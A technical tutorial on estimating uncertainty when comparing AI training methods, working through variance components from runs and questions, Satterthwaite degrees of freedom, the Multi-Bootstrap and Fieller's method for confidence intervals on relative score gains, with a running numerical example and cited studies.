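### The running example

Suppose the scores of each method's five runs on the shared test have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, or 0.02 as a proportion. The variance between runs is then 0.0004, which includes answer noise because it comes from the observed scores. Suppose also that the question effects have a variance of 0.14 and a correlation of 0.8 between the methods.

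Part of that 0.0004 comes from the interaction. When accuracy is 40%, a single right-or-wrong result has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The run effects are tiny by comparison, so subtracting the 0.14 for questions leaves about 0.10 for the interaction. Averaged over 1,000 questions, the interaction contributes 0.0001 to the variance between runs, which leaves 0.0003 for the run effects.

| Source | Variance | Divide by | Contribution to the variance of the mean |
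|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.0003 | 5 | 0.00006 |
| Questions | 0.14 | 1,000 | 0.00014 |
| Interaction | 0.10 | 5,000 | 0.00002 |
| Total | | | 0.00022 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.00022, or 1.5 points. The new method has almost the same components, so its mean also has a variance of 0.00022. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.14/1,000 = 0.000112, which makes the correlation between the two means about 0.5.

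For a claim about these exact 1,000 questions, only the variation between runs counts. Each model's mean then has a variance of 0.0004/5 = 0.00008, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points, and the covariance between the two means is zero.

### Counting the interaction only once

In practice, researchers start from a table of results with one row per run and one column per question. The two obvious summaries are $s^2$, the variance of the run scores, and $v^2$, the variance across questions after averaging over the runs. Both already contain some of the interaction. On average, $s^2$ equals the run variance plus $\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}/n$, and $v^2$ equals the question variance plus $\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}/R$. Adding $s^2/R$ and $v^2/n$ therefore counts the interaction twice, and the correct estimate subtracts it once:

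$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar{x}) = \frac{s^2}{R} + \frac{v^2}{n} - \frac{e^2}{Rn}.$$

To find $e^2$, we subtract the run's mean and the question's mean from each result and add back the overall mean. We then square these remainders, add them up and divide the sum by $(R-1)(n-1)$.

In the running example, $v^2$ is 0.14 + 0.10/5 = 0.16. The estimate is 0.00008 + 0.00016 − 0.00002 = 0.00022. Without the subtraction, it would be 0.00024, and the standard error would rise only from 1.48 to 1.55 points. *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions* applies the same rule to some clinical trials, adding two sources of variation and subtracting their overlap once.

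The covariance needs no such correction, because the interactions of separately trained methods are independent. Researchers can take the covariance between the two methods' per-question averages and divide it by $n$. Multiplying the observed correlation by the corrected question variance would make the covariance too small, because noise in the averages weakens the correlation. Here the observed correlation would be 0.112/0.16 = 0.7 instead of 0.8.

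The share of the spread between runs that comes from interaction varies greatly. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and found that its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. After removing the part due to luck on individual images, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.033 points in accuracy on new images. Runs that did well on one half of the test did barely better than average on the other half. For a large version of BERT, 1,000 fine-tuning runs had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test, and 2.08 points after the same correction. Adding answer noise to the observed spread between runs would therefore count most of the classifier's variance twice, but little of BERT's.

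### A fresh test for each run

In a nested design, scores vary between runs because of the seeds, the questions and their interaction. Knopov and Shvai show that dividing the variance of these scores by the number of runs therefore gives the whole variance of the mean. In the running example, a single score would have a variance of 0.0003 + 0.24/1,000 = 0.00054, and the mean of five would have a variance of 0.000108. The standard error falls from 1.5 to 1.0 points because the five runs use 5,000 different questions instead of 1,000. If the two methods also have separate questions, the covariance between their mean scores is zero.

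One shared test of 1,000 questions measures the difference between the methods as precisely as the nested design, which uses ten fresh tests with 10,000 questions in total. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. With a shared test this is 2 × 0.00022 − 2 × 0.000112 = 0.000216, and with ten fresh tests it is 2 × 0.000108, also 0.000216. The two agree exactly because a correlation of 0.8 removes four fifths of the question variance from the difference, and so does giving each method five times as many questions.

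### Hardware and data splits

If all runs use the same setup, the spread between them doesn't include the effect of hardware. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying choices that would otherwise be fixed, such as the scoring method, and averaging over them, or reporting separately how much the result depends on them.

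If a claim extends to other hardware, we add the variance between hardware setups, divided by the number of setups, to the variance of each mean. If setups differ with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and all five runs use one setup, this adds 0.0001, raising the variance of each mean from 0.00022 to 0.00032. If each run uses a different, randomly chosen setup, the observed spread between runs already includes the hardware variance, so we add nothing. Hardware also adds to the covariance if it shifts both methods' scores in the same direction, as it might under a strict time limit.

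Data splits look like a nested design when each run draws its own training and test examples. But the splits come from one dataset, so they overlap, and the runs are not independent. With $J$ splits and a correlation $\rho_{\text{split}}$ between their scores, the variance of the mean is

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho_{\text{split}}}{1-\rho_{\text{split}}}\right).$$

The second term does not shrink as researchers add splits. *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for estimating treatment effects as ratios, uses a correction of this type, from Nadeau and Bengio, for its 30 random splits. On most of its real datasets, an example in one test set had a 20% chance of being in another. If the choice of test examples caused all the variation, the correlation between results from different splits would be 0.2. The correct variance would then be 8.5 times the usual $s^2/30$, and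 the standard error 2.9 times as large.

### Effective degrees of freedom

With only five runs per method, the critical value has to be larger than 1.96. Its exact value depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind a variance estimate. Five runs give four degrees of freedom, because once the mean is known, four deviations from it determine the fifth, and a thousand questions give 999 for the same reason.

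A variance that combines both sources needs a number in between. If it is the sum of terms $v_k$ with $\nu_k$ degrees of freedom each, Satterthwaite's formula gives the effective number as

$$\nu = \frac{\left(\sum_k v_k\right)^2}{\sum_k v_k^2/\nu_k}.$$

For one mean in the running example, the formula gives about 30. Fieller's method, however, works with the new method's score minus a candidate ratio times the baseline's score. At a ratio of 1.15, the variance of that quantity is

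$$0.00022 + 1.15^2 \times 0.00022 - 2 \times 1.15 \times 0.000112 = 0.000253.$$

The new method's runs contribute 0.00008 of this and the baseline's runs contribute 1.15² × 0.00008 = 0.000106, with four degrees of freedom each. The questions contribute the rest, but with 999 degrees of freedom their term in the denominator is negligible. This leaves

$$\nu \approx \frac{0.000253^2}{0.00008^2/4 + 0.000106^2/4} \approx 15.$$

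The 95% critical value for 15 degrees of freedom is 2.13. For a claim about these exact questions, only the run terms remain, so there are about 8 degrees of freedom and the critical value is 2.31.

Satterthwaite's formula is an approximation that treats the estimated variances as exact. If each method's five scores had, by chance, a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, the formula would give about 47 degrees of freedom. The interval would then be narrower because both the standard error and the critical value would be smaller. Even so, *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* cites evidence that the Satterthwaite correction controls false positives better than a common alternative in medical trials with few groups.

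Statistical software can do these calculations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a short R recipe for a statistical model with crossed effects and Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom.

### When shared seeds create covariance

Researchers often train both methods with the same list of seeds. If a seed that helps one method also helps the other, their run effects are correlated, and the covariance of the means increases by the covariance between matched runs divided by $R$. In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 between matched runs would add 0.5 × 0.0004/5 = 0.00004, raising the covariance of the means from 0.000112 to 0.000152.

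In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found much stronger correlations in a simulated economy where an AI government learned tax policy with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the outcomes of the two versions had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, basic income changed the Gini coefficient for wealth by −0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were paired by seed and −0.097 to 0.018 when they were treated as independent. But here the seed also fixed the economy's starting conditions and random events, which affected both versions.

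Two neural networks that share only the seed number may show no such correlation. Reveron-Fonseca trained an agent with memory and one without it on the same 30 seeds, which also fixed the order of the training maps. Their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the scores were independent, the gap between matched runs would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points. The published interval for the average gap implies about 12.2, so sharing seeds did essentially nothing to reduce the noise. Training can be extremely sensitive to its starting point. Jordan repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit in the initial weights was enough to produce the full variation between runs, although the result depended on the length of training.

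Results from the two methods are more likely to be correlated when their runs share more than a seed number, such as the same pretrained model. But five matched pairs are too few to measure the correlation. Even if the true correlation is zero, the observed one falls between −0.88 and 0.88 in 95% of experiments. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which trained small language models in 16 configurations, warns that errors may be correlated across configurations because they share data streams. Two seeds were too few to estimate that covariance, so the paper reported the results of both.

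Without a good reason to expect a correlation, it is safer to set this part of the covariance to zero. This makes the interval for an improvement too wide if the true correlation is positive and too narrow if it is negative. Sellam and colleagues see little reason to expect a negative correlation.

### Common mistakes

The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that several shortcuts would give in the running example for a claim about questions in general.

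| Calculation | One mean score | Difference between methods |
|---|---|---|
| All sources and the shared test | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 independent results per method | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Question noise only | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Run noise only | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| All sources, but no covariance | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Treating five runs on 1,000 questions as 5,000 independent results ignores that many of them share a run or a question. The standard error of a single mean then comes out at less than half its correct value. A bootstrap that redraws the 5,000 results individually has the same flaw. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that this method correctly estimates the variance from the interaction between runs and questions but understates the variance from runs and from questions. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in notes that an AI agent writes to itself, 45 runs came from only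 nine seeds and carried as much information as 12 independent runs. Treating all 45 as independent gave a standard error of 0.056 instead of 0.105.

Another common mistake is to average over the runs, resample only the questions and present the result as the total uncertainty. When Knopov and Shvai simulated such intervals with large variation between seeds, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, and adding more runs did not help. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) calculates intervals this way from three seeds per model, but it states that the intervals leave out seed variation and reports each seed's results separately.

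Reporting question noise and run noise separately is more informative, but neither is the total uncertainty. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) trained each model with three seeds and tested it on 1,000 examples. They compared two models on a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer matches a reference text. The models differed by 0.09 points. Redrawing the test examples gave a 95% interval from −0.50 to 0.31 for the difference, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.2. The spread between seeds implies a standard error of about 0.7. Combining the two standard errors gives slightly more than 0.7, so the interval from redrawing examples reflects only a small part of the uncertainty about the training procedures.

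Ignoring the shared test usually makes an interval too wide. In the running example, the standard error of the difference rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points. This mistake can be hard to notice when software computes the standard errors. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier draft of its analysis that included an effect for each category of question but none for each individual question, so the standard errors were close to those for models tested on different questions. A similar result in another analysis suggests that its statistical model leaves out the question effects.

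### The Multi-Bootstrap

Instead of estimating each component, researchers can redraw runs and questions and see how much the mean scores change. Sellam and colleagues introduced a procedure for this, the Multi-Bootstrap, together with their 25 retrained copies of BERT, the MultiBERTs. For the running example, it works as follows:

1. Put each method's results in a table with 1,000 rows for the questions and five columns for the runs.
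2. Draw 1,000 questions at random, with repeats allowed.
3. Draw five runs at random, with repeats allowed and independently of the questions.
4. Average the results of the drawn runs on the drawn questions to get one new mean score for each method.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, such as 1,000. The variance of each method's new means and the covariance between them are the three inputs for Fieller's method.

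Both methods must be scored on the same drawn questions in each repetition, or the covariance from the shared test disappears. The paired and unpaired designs differ in step 3. In the paired design, each run of the new method has a matching run of the baseline, for example because both started from the same pretrained model, and researchers draw matching runs together. In the unpaired design, they draw each method's runs separately. If the baseline is a single fixed model, they redraw only the new method's runs.

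If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, researchers average over those runs every time they draw the pretrained model. Treating all fine-tuning runs as independent draws would repeat the mistake made with the 5,000 results.

Sellam and colleagues tested the procedure on gender bias in BERT. To try to reduce the bias, they continued training the 25 existing models on extra sentences with swapped pronouns, such as "he" for "she". The bias score was the correlation between a model's bias for each of 60 occupations and the real share of women or men in that occupation. The extra training lowered the score from 0.42 to 0.26. In the paired design, the *p*-value (here the share of redraws in which the effect had the opposite sign) was 0.001.

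They also trained 25 new models on these sentences from scratch. The new models had a bias score of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the models with continued training. The new models had no matching runs, so the comparison used the unpaired design. Redrawing only the seeds gave a *p*-value of 0.005, redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053, and redrawing both gave 0.132. The difference looked clear from the seeds alone, but it could plausibly be due to chance once the occupations also varied.

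The Multi-Bootstrap is accurate with many runs and questions, but it makes two errors with only five runs. Redrawing $R$ runs gives a run variance that is $(R-1)/R$ of the correct value, or 0.8 with five runs. It also overstates the interaction variance, because the interaction affects the result through the drawn runs, the drawn questions and their combination. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that the bootstrap variance is about three times too high when the interaction is the only source of variation and there are many rows and columns. With five runs, the factor is about 2.6. In the running example, the expected variance is 0.8 × 0.00006 + 0.00014 + 2.6 × 0.00002 = 0.00024, which is close to the correct 0.00022 because the errors partly cancel.

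They do not always cancel. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations of a similar bootstrap, 95% intervals covered the true value 84% of the time with two runs and large seed variation, but 94–95% of the time with five to eight runs. When the interaction dominated, coverage was 98–100%. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method gives the correct variance for crossed effects, so a better way of redrawing cannot remove the problem entirely. With few runs, the variance formulas are therefore the better choice for simple averages. The bootstrap is more useful for scores that have no simple variance formula, if there are enough runs to redraw.

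## Computing the interval with Fieller's method

Fieller's method tests each possible ratio by turning it into a difference. If the true score ratio in the running example were 1.10, the new method's true score minus 1.10 times the baseline's true score would be zero. The measured difference is 46 − 1.10 × 40 = 2 points. If noise could easily produce a difference of 2 points, 1.10 belongs in the interval. The full interval contains every ratio that passes this test.

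### Testing one candidate ratio

As before, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the measured mean scores of the baseline and the new method. Write $V_x$ and $V_y$ for their variances and $C$ for their covariance. For a candidate ratio $r$, the quantity $\bar{y} - r\bar{x}$ has the variance $V_y - 2rC + r^2V_x$. Dividing the quantity by its standard error gives

$$T(r) = \frac{\bar{y} - r\bar{x}}{\sqrt{V_y - 2rC + r^2V_x}}.$$

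If $r$ is the true ratio, $T(r)$ approximately follows Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails that allow for the uncertainty in the estimated variances. The Fieller set contains every $r$ for which $T(r)$ lies between $-t$ and $t$, where $t$ is the critical value. With a 95% critical value, $T(r)$ at the true ratio lies in this range in about 95% of experiments, so the set contains the true ratio equally often.

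In the running example, both variances are 0.00022 and the covariance is 0.000112. Satterthwaite's formula gave 14.6 degrees of freedom (about 15), so the critical value is 2.14. In principle the degrees of freedom depend on $r$, but here they stay at 14.6 for every ratio in the table.

| Candidate ratio | Relative gain | New score minus ratio times baseline (points) | Standard error (points) | $T(r)$ | Kept? |
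|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 6 | 1.47 | 4.08 | no |
| 1.05 | 5% | 4 | 1.51 | 2.65 | no |
| 1.10 | 10% | 2 | 1.55 | 1.29 | yes |
| 1.15 | 15% | 0 | 1.59 | 0 | yes |
| 1.20 | 20% | −2 | 1.64 | −1.22 | yes |
| 1.25 | 25% | −4 | 1.68 | −2.37 | no |

The lower limit is therefore between 5% and 10%, and the upper limit is between 20% and 25%.

### Solving for the limits

A formula gives the exact limits. Squaring the condition that $T(r)$ lies between $-t$ and $t$ gives

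$$(\bar{y} - r\bar{x})^2 \le t^2\left(V_y - 2rC + r^2V_x\right).$$

Moving everything to the left and collecting the powers of $r$ turns this into

$$\left(\bar{x}^2 - t^2V_x\right)r^2 - 2\left(\bar{x}\bar{y} - t^2C\right)r + \left(\bar{y}^2 - t^2V_y\right) \le 0.$$

If the coefficient of $r^2$ is positive, the left side is a parabola that opens upwards. It is negative between its two roots, which are the limits of the interval:

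$$r = \frac{\left(\bar{x}\bar{y} - t^2C\right) \pm \sqrt{\left(\bar{x}\bar{y} - t^2C\right)^2 - \left(\bar{x}^2 - t^2V_x\right)\left(\bar{y}^2 - t^2V_y\right)}}{\bar{x}^2 - t^2V_x}.$$

In this case the roots always exist, because the measured ratio $\bar{y}/\bar{x}$ gives $T = 0$ and so passes the test. The coefficient of $r^2$ is positive when the baseline's mean is more than $t$ standard errors from zero. Otherwise the Fieller set is unbounded. In the running example, the baseline's mean is 27 standard errors from zero.

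With scores as proportions, the calculation is:

1. The squared critical value is 2.14² = 4.58.
2. The coefficient of $r^2$ is 0.40² − 4.58 × 0.00022 = 0.158992.
3. The middle term is 0.40 × 0.46 − 4.58 × 0.000112 = 0.183487.
4. The last term is 0.46² − 4.58 × 0.00022 = 0.210592.
5. The quantity under the root is 0.183487² − 0.158992 × 0.210592 = 0.000185, and its square root is 0.0136.
6. The limits are (0.1835 − 0.0136)/0.1590 = 1.069 and (0.1835 + 0.0136)/0.1590 = 1.240.

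Subtracting one gives a relative gain of 15% with a 95% interval from 6.9% to 24.0%.

Step 5 subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so early rounding can ruin it. With three decimal places in steps 2 to 4, the quantity under the root comes out negative and the interval seems not to exist. An equivalent expression for that quantity avoids the problem:

$$t^2\left[\bar{x}^2V_y - 2\bar{x}\bar{y}C + \bar{y}^2V_x - t^2\left(V_xV_y - C^2\right)\right].$$

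The interval extends 8.1 percentage points below the estimate and 9.0 above it because the standard errors in the table grow with the candidate ratio. A larger ratio multiplies the baseline's noise by more, so a high candidate has to be further from 1.15 than a low one before the test rejects it.

### What the training runs contribute

Ignoring training variation makes the interval less than half as wide as the correct one. Setting the run effects and the interaction to zero leaves only the question variance of 0.00014 for each mean, with the same covariance. The uncertainty then no longer seems to depend on the five runs, so the critical value falls to 1.96, whose square is 3.84. The three terms become 0.159462, 0.183570 and 0.211062, and the square root becomes 0.00644. The limits are 0.177134/0.159462 = 1.111 and 0.190005/0.159462 = 1.192, so the interval for the relative gain is 11.1%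 to 19.2%.

| Sources included | Critical value | 95% interval for the 15% gain |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 2.14 | 6.9% to 24.0% |
| All sources, large-sample critical value | 1.96 | 7.5% to 23.2% |
| Run effects and interaction set to zero | 1.96 | 11.1% to 19.2% |
| Questions resampled after averaging over runs | 1.96 | 9.9% to 20.4% |
| Runs only, for these exact 1,000 questions | 2.31 | 7.4% to 23.2% |

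Most of the narrowing comes from the missing variance rather than the smaller critical value. A researcher who averages over the runs and resamples the questions would get the result in the fourth row, because the averages still contain a fifth of the interaction variance.

The interval in the last row applies only to the exact questions on this test, yet it is nearly as wide as the one in the first row. This is because both methods answer the same questions, which already cancels most of the question noise in the first row, and because an interval based only on five runs per method needs a larger critical value.

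### Tangent lines to an ellipse

The method also has a geometric form, which von Luxburg and Franz used in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) to prove that it works. With the baseline's score on the horizontal axis and the new method's on the vertical axis, the two measured scores are the point (40, 46). Each possible ratio is the slope of a line through the origin, and the line through this point has a slope of 46/40 = 1.15, the measured score ratio.

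The next step is to draw an ellipse around the point to represent the noise. The ellipse extends $t$ standard errors from the point in each direction, here from 36.8 to 43.2 horizontally and from 42.8 to 49.2 vertically. Two lines from the origin just touch the ellipse, one below and one above. Their slopes, 1.069 and 1.240, are the limits of the confidence interval.

The reason is that projecting the plane along the line of slope $r$ through the origin turns the line into a point and the ellipse into an interval. Up to a change of scale, this interval is the ordinary confidence interval for $\bar{y} - r\bar{x}$, and the point is zero. The line therefore meets the ellipse exactly when the interval contains zero, which is when $r$ passes its test. The lines that meet the ellipse fill the wedge between the two tangents.

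Both models take the same test, so the errors in their scores are positively correlated. This covariance stretches the ellipse up and to the right, roughly along the line of slope 1.15, so the ellipse spans a narrow angle as seen from the origin. Without the covariance, the ellipse would be a circle, and the same critical value would give a wider interval, from 3.6% to 27.9%.

With normally distributed scores and a critical value of 1.96, the ellipse contains both true scores in only about 85% of experiments. That is enough for a 95% interval for the ratio, because the interval contains the true ratio whenever the ellipse touches the line through the origin with that slope, and the ellipse can cross that line without containing the true point.

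When the baseline's score is close to zero relative to its noise, the ellipse reaches the vertical axis. The wedge then includes a vertical line, whose slope is infinite, so the confidence set is unbounded.

### Agreement with the test of the difference

The interval for the relative gain cannot contradict the significance test that many papers report for the difference between two scores, provided that both use the same standard errors, covariance and critical value.

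The proof takes one substitution. A relative gain of 0% is a score ratio of 1. By definition, the Fieller set excludes 1 exactly when $T(1)$ is outside the range from $-t$ to $t$. Putting $r = 1$ into the formula gives

$$T(1) = \frac{\bar{y} - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{V_y - 2C + V_x}},$$

which is the difference between the scores divided by the standard error of that difference. This is the statistic of the ordinary t-test, and the test rejects equality under the same condition. The two decisions are one inequality, even when the Fieller set is unbounded.

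In the running example, $T(1)$ is 4.08, above the critical value of 2.14, so the intervals for the difference (2.9 to 9.1 points) and the relative gain (6.9% to 24.0%) both exclude zero. The interval for the reduction in errors must also exclude zero. The error rates are 60% and 54%, with the same variances and covariance as the scores, and Fieller's method gives a reduction of 10% with an interval from 4.9% to 14.9%.

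Apparent contradictions between two analyses come from different inputs. For example, one may include the covariance from the shared test while the other leaves it out, or one may use a critical value of 1.96 and the other 2.14. A result near the boundary can then be significant in one analysis but not the other.

The same reasoning works for any threshold. A laboratory that adopts a method only if it gains at least 5% can check whether the whole interval lies above 5%, which it does here. Either model can be the denominator. If we divide the baseline's score by the new method's, the statistic has the same size at the inverse ratio, so the limits become 1/1.240 = 0.807 and 1/1.069 = 0.936. The baseline therefore scores 6.4% to 19.3% less than the new method.

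### When the interval is exact

The 95% coverage is exact if $T$ follows Student's t-distribution exactly. According to Franz, it does if the two means are normally distributed and their variances and covariance are known except for a common scale factor, which the researcher estimates independently of the means.

Von Luxburg and Franz prove that Fieller's method is exact when the variances are unknown and the data are independent pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from a joint normal distribution. If $r$ is the true ratio, the differences $y_i - rx_i$ are independent and normal with mean zero, and $T(r)$ is the ordinary t-statistic for their average, with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom for $n$ pairs.

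For a claim about these specific 1,000 questions, the running example can meet these conditions if run scores are normally distributed and each baseline run is paired with a run of the new method. Five pairs give four degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.78. If the observed covariance were zero, the exact interval would be 6.0% to 24.9%, somewhat wider than the 7.4% to 23.2% from Satterthwaite's formula.

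The main interval, from 6.9% to 24.0%, is approximate. It combines variances from runs and questions in proportions that have to be estimated, and Satterthwaite's formula only approximates the distribution of the combined variance. The scores are also averages of right and wrong answers, which are not normally distributed. Averaging over 1,000 questions makes the question noise nearly normal, but averaging over five runs removes much less of any non-normality in the run effects. If one run in three collapses, as in the Greek experiment, the interval can be badly wrong.

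Small tests are another problem. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, such as the 30-question AIME'24, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals that assume averages are normally distributed. The central limit theorem (CLT) is the usual justification for that assumption.

An approximate Fieller interval can also be too wide. *Measured or Real?* (2026) used one for a correlation corrected for unreliable measurements. Across 4,000 simulated experiments, the nominal 90% interval contained the true value at least 95% of the time. When the reliability of the measurements was only 0.2, the average interval was about 1.9 wide on a scale from −1 to 1, so it ruled out almost none of the possible values.

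### From insulin to computer performance

Fieller's method comes from tests of drugs and vitamins on animals. To measure the strength of a new batch, researchers gave it to some animals and a standard preparation to others. They divided the difference in response by the slope of the line relating response to dose. Both the difference and the slope were noisy, and the usual formula for the error in their ratio was only approximate.

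Irwin, writing in the early 1940s in *On the Calculation of the Error of Biological Assays*, believed that Bliss was the first to calculate exact limits, in a numerical example in 1935. Eisenhart published a derivation for particular cases in 1939. Fieller published another in 1940, in the appendix to a paper on standardizing insulin. There Fieller also gave the general result and promised to discuss it more fully elsewhere. Later researchers usually cite Fieller's 1954 paper, *Some Problems in Interval Estimation*, for the method.

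The closest precedent for comparing AI models comes from research on the speed of computer programs. In *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, Kalibera and Jones (2020) surveyed 122 papers published in 2011 at five leading venues for programming languages and computer systems. Of these, 90 measured execution time and 65 reported a ratio of execution times. In 71 of the 90, the researchers ignored measurement uncertainty. Only three papers gave an uncertainty for a ratio. One was by Kalibera and Jones themselves, and the other two seem to have included the noise of the new system but not of the old one.

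The field's textbooks recommended drawing a separate confidence interval for each system and checking whether the two overlap. Kalibera and Jones object that this gives only a yes or no, and that it is much stricter than it looks. If the systems are equally fast, two separate 95% intervals fail to overlap in less than 1% of cases, not 5%. In the running example, the separate intervals are 37.0% to 43.0% for the baseline and 43.0% to 49.0% for the new method. They overlap slightly before rounding, so the check finds no clear difference, although the t-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.001.

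Kalibera and Jones instead compute a Fieller interval for the ratio. Their statistical model has several levels of random effects. Compiling the same source code twice can produce programs of different speeds, and speed also varies between runs of one program and between measurements within a run. The variance of the overall mean is the variance between the compiled programs' averages, divided by the number of programs. This is the nested design from the previous section, with compiled programs in place of trained models.

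Their worked example has three compiled programs for each system, two executions of each program and two measurements per execution. The old system averages 10.5 and the new one 6.5, so the new system seems to need 38% less time. The variances between the program averages are 5.8 and 4.6. With two degrees of freedom, the squared critical value is 18.5, and the formula gives

$$\frac{68.3 \pm 60.2}{74.5},$$

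or an interval from 0.1 to 1.7. The new system could need 90% less time or 70% more. Each system has twelve measurements, but only three programs, and the number of programs determines the critical value.

AI researchers need to change this formula when they evaluate both methods on the same test, because Kalibera and Jones assume that the two systems are independent and therefore include no covariance term. Their design also has strictly nested levels, whereas most AI evaluations are crossed.

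### How well the method performed in simulations

Kalibera and Jones tested the method on ten variants of four benchmark programs. They compiled the underlying software platform 150 times and ran each benchmark 100 times per compilation. To measure coverage, they simulated normally distributed data with the observed variances and a true ratio of 0.95. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true ratio about 99% of the time with three compilations per system, less than 98% with ten, and 95–96% with 50. When they used 1.96 as the critical value, coverage was about 88% with three compilations and above 90% with five. Running each program more often did not affect coverage.

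The degrees of freedom can explain both errors. For three compilations, Kalibera and Jones used two degrees of freedom, the number of compilations minus one, but two systems with equal variances provide about four between them. A t-distribution with four degrees of freedom has 98.7% of its probability within ±4.30, their critical value, and 88% within ±1.96. These figures match the simulations, which supports using Satterthwaite's formula when there are only a few training runs.

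For comparison, they tried a bootstrap that redraws compilations, executions and measurements. On the benchmarks where compilation mattered little, its coverage was about 95% with three compilations but rose to 98–99% with 50, so more data made the coverage less accurate.

They measured false alarms on the real data by drawing two sets of compilations of the same system and checking whether the interval excluded a ratio of 1. With Fieller's method, the false-alarm rate approached the intended 5% as the number of compilations grew, even though execution times are not normally distributed. Ignoring small changes reduced the number of compilations needed. For one benchmark, a Fourier transform, three compilations were enough for a false-alarm rate of 2% if only changes above 2% counted.

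The results were much worse with a single compilation per system. After 100 executions of that one program, nearly 60% of comparisons between identical systems showed a difference. More executions produced more false alarms, because the interval narrowed around the speed of one particular program. Reducing false alarms to 5% for the Fourier transform would have meant ignoring all changes below almost 9%.

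Comparing one training run per method has the same flaw. Suppose two training methods are equally good and have the variances of the running example. If researchers train one model with each and consider only the noise from questions and answers, they will find a significant difference 28% of the time with 1,000 questions and 69% of the time with 10,000. The rate rises because a larger test measures the difference between the two models more precisely, but that difference is due to their seeds.

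### Fieller intervals for production language models

Companies already use Fieller's method to compare language models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, Meta randomly gave some users the new model and others the current one for a week, and reported the percentage lift, the relative gain in average engagement. "Breadth" measures how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" measures how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all.

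Nie and colleagues chose Fieller's method because symmetric intervals can be unreliable for a ratio when the denominator is uncertain or the data are skewed. The two groups contain different users, so the covariance between their averages is zero, and there are enough users for Nie and colleagues to use 1.96 as the critical value. The ninth version raised depth by 1.38%, with an interval extending 4.41 percentage points below that estimate and 4.62 above it. The asymmetry is slight because the control group's average is precise.

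According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures. But in the results table, only six of the eight have positive estimates for both measures, and only four have intervals entirely above zero for both. The twelfth version's interval for depth is entirely below zero, from −5.6% to −0.2%.

The variance in these intervals comes from differences between users, whereas in the running example it comes from differences between training runs and between questions. The intervals therefore suit a choice between two finished models. But Nie and colleagues also used these tests to judge changes to the training recipe, such as switching reinforcement-learning methods. Judging such a change also requires the variance from the training seed, which the intervals leave out.

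The omission could matter even with millions of users. The eleventh version raised breadth by 4.47% ± 1.0 points. If retraining either model with a new seed changed its average breadth by a standard deviation of 1%, the margin for a claim about the recipes would be about 3.1 points instead of 1.0. Adding more users could not bring it below 2.9.

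## What to do when the denominator is too noisy

Fieller's method gives an ordinary interval only if the baseline's score differs significantly from zero. On a benchmark so hard that the baseline gets almost nothing right, this condition can fail, and the data then set no upper limit on the score ratio. The quantity

$$g = \frac{t^2V_x}{\bar{x}^2}$$

measures how close a comparison is to that point. It is the baseline's margin of error, $t$ standard errors, divided by its score and then squared. If $g$ is below 1, the baseline's own confidence interval excludes zero and the Fieller set is a finite interval. In the running example, $g$ is 4.58 × 0.00022/0.40² = 0.006.

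Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for the limits by $\bar{x}^2$ turns its denominator into $1-g$, so the upper limit grows without bound as $g$ approaches 1. Suppose a baseline scores 2% on a hard benchmark and a new model scores 10% with a standard error of 2 points. The errors are independent and the critical value is 1.96. The measured ratio is 5, and the limits depend on the baseline's standard error as follows.

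| Baseline's standard error (points) | $g$ | Lower limit of the ratio | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 2.1 | 250 |
| 1.2 | 1.38 | 2.0 | none |

The lower limit hardly moves, while the upper limit disappears. When Franz recalculated the interval for a published ratio, the denominator was only just significant and the upper limit was 498. With slightly more noise, the interval would have had no upper limit.

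### The three shapes of a Fieller set

In the last row of the table, the coefficient of $r^2$ in Fieller's inequality is 2² − 3.84 × 1.2² = −1.53, with scores in percentage points. The full inequality is

$$-1.53r^2 - 40r + 84.6 \le 0.$$

This parabola opens downwards, so it is negative outside its two roots, −28 and 1.97. The Fieller set therefore contains every ratio that is at most −28 or at least 1.97.

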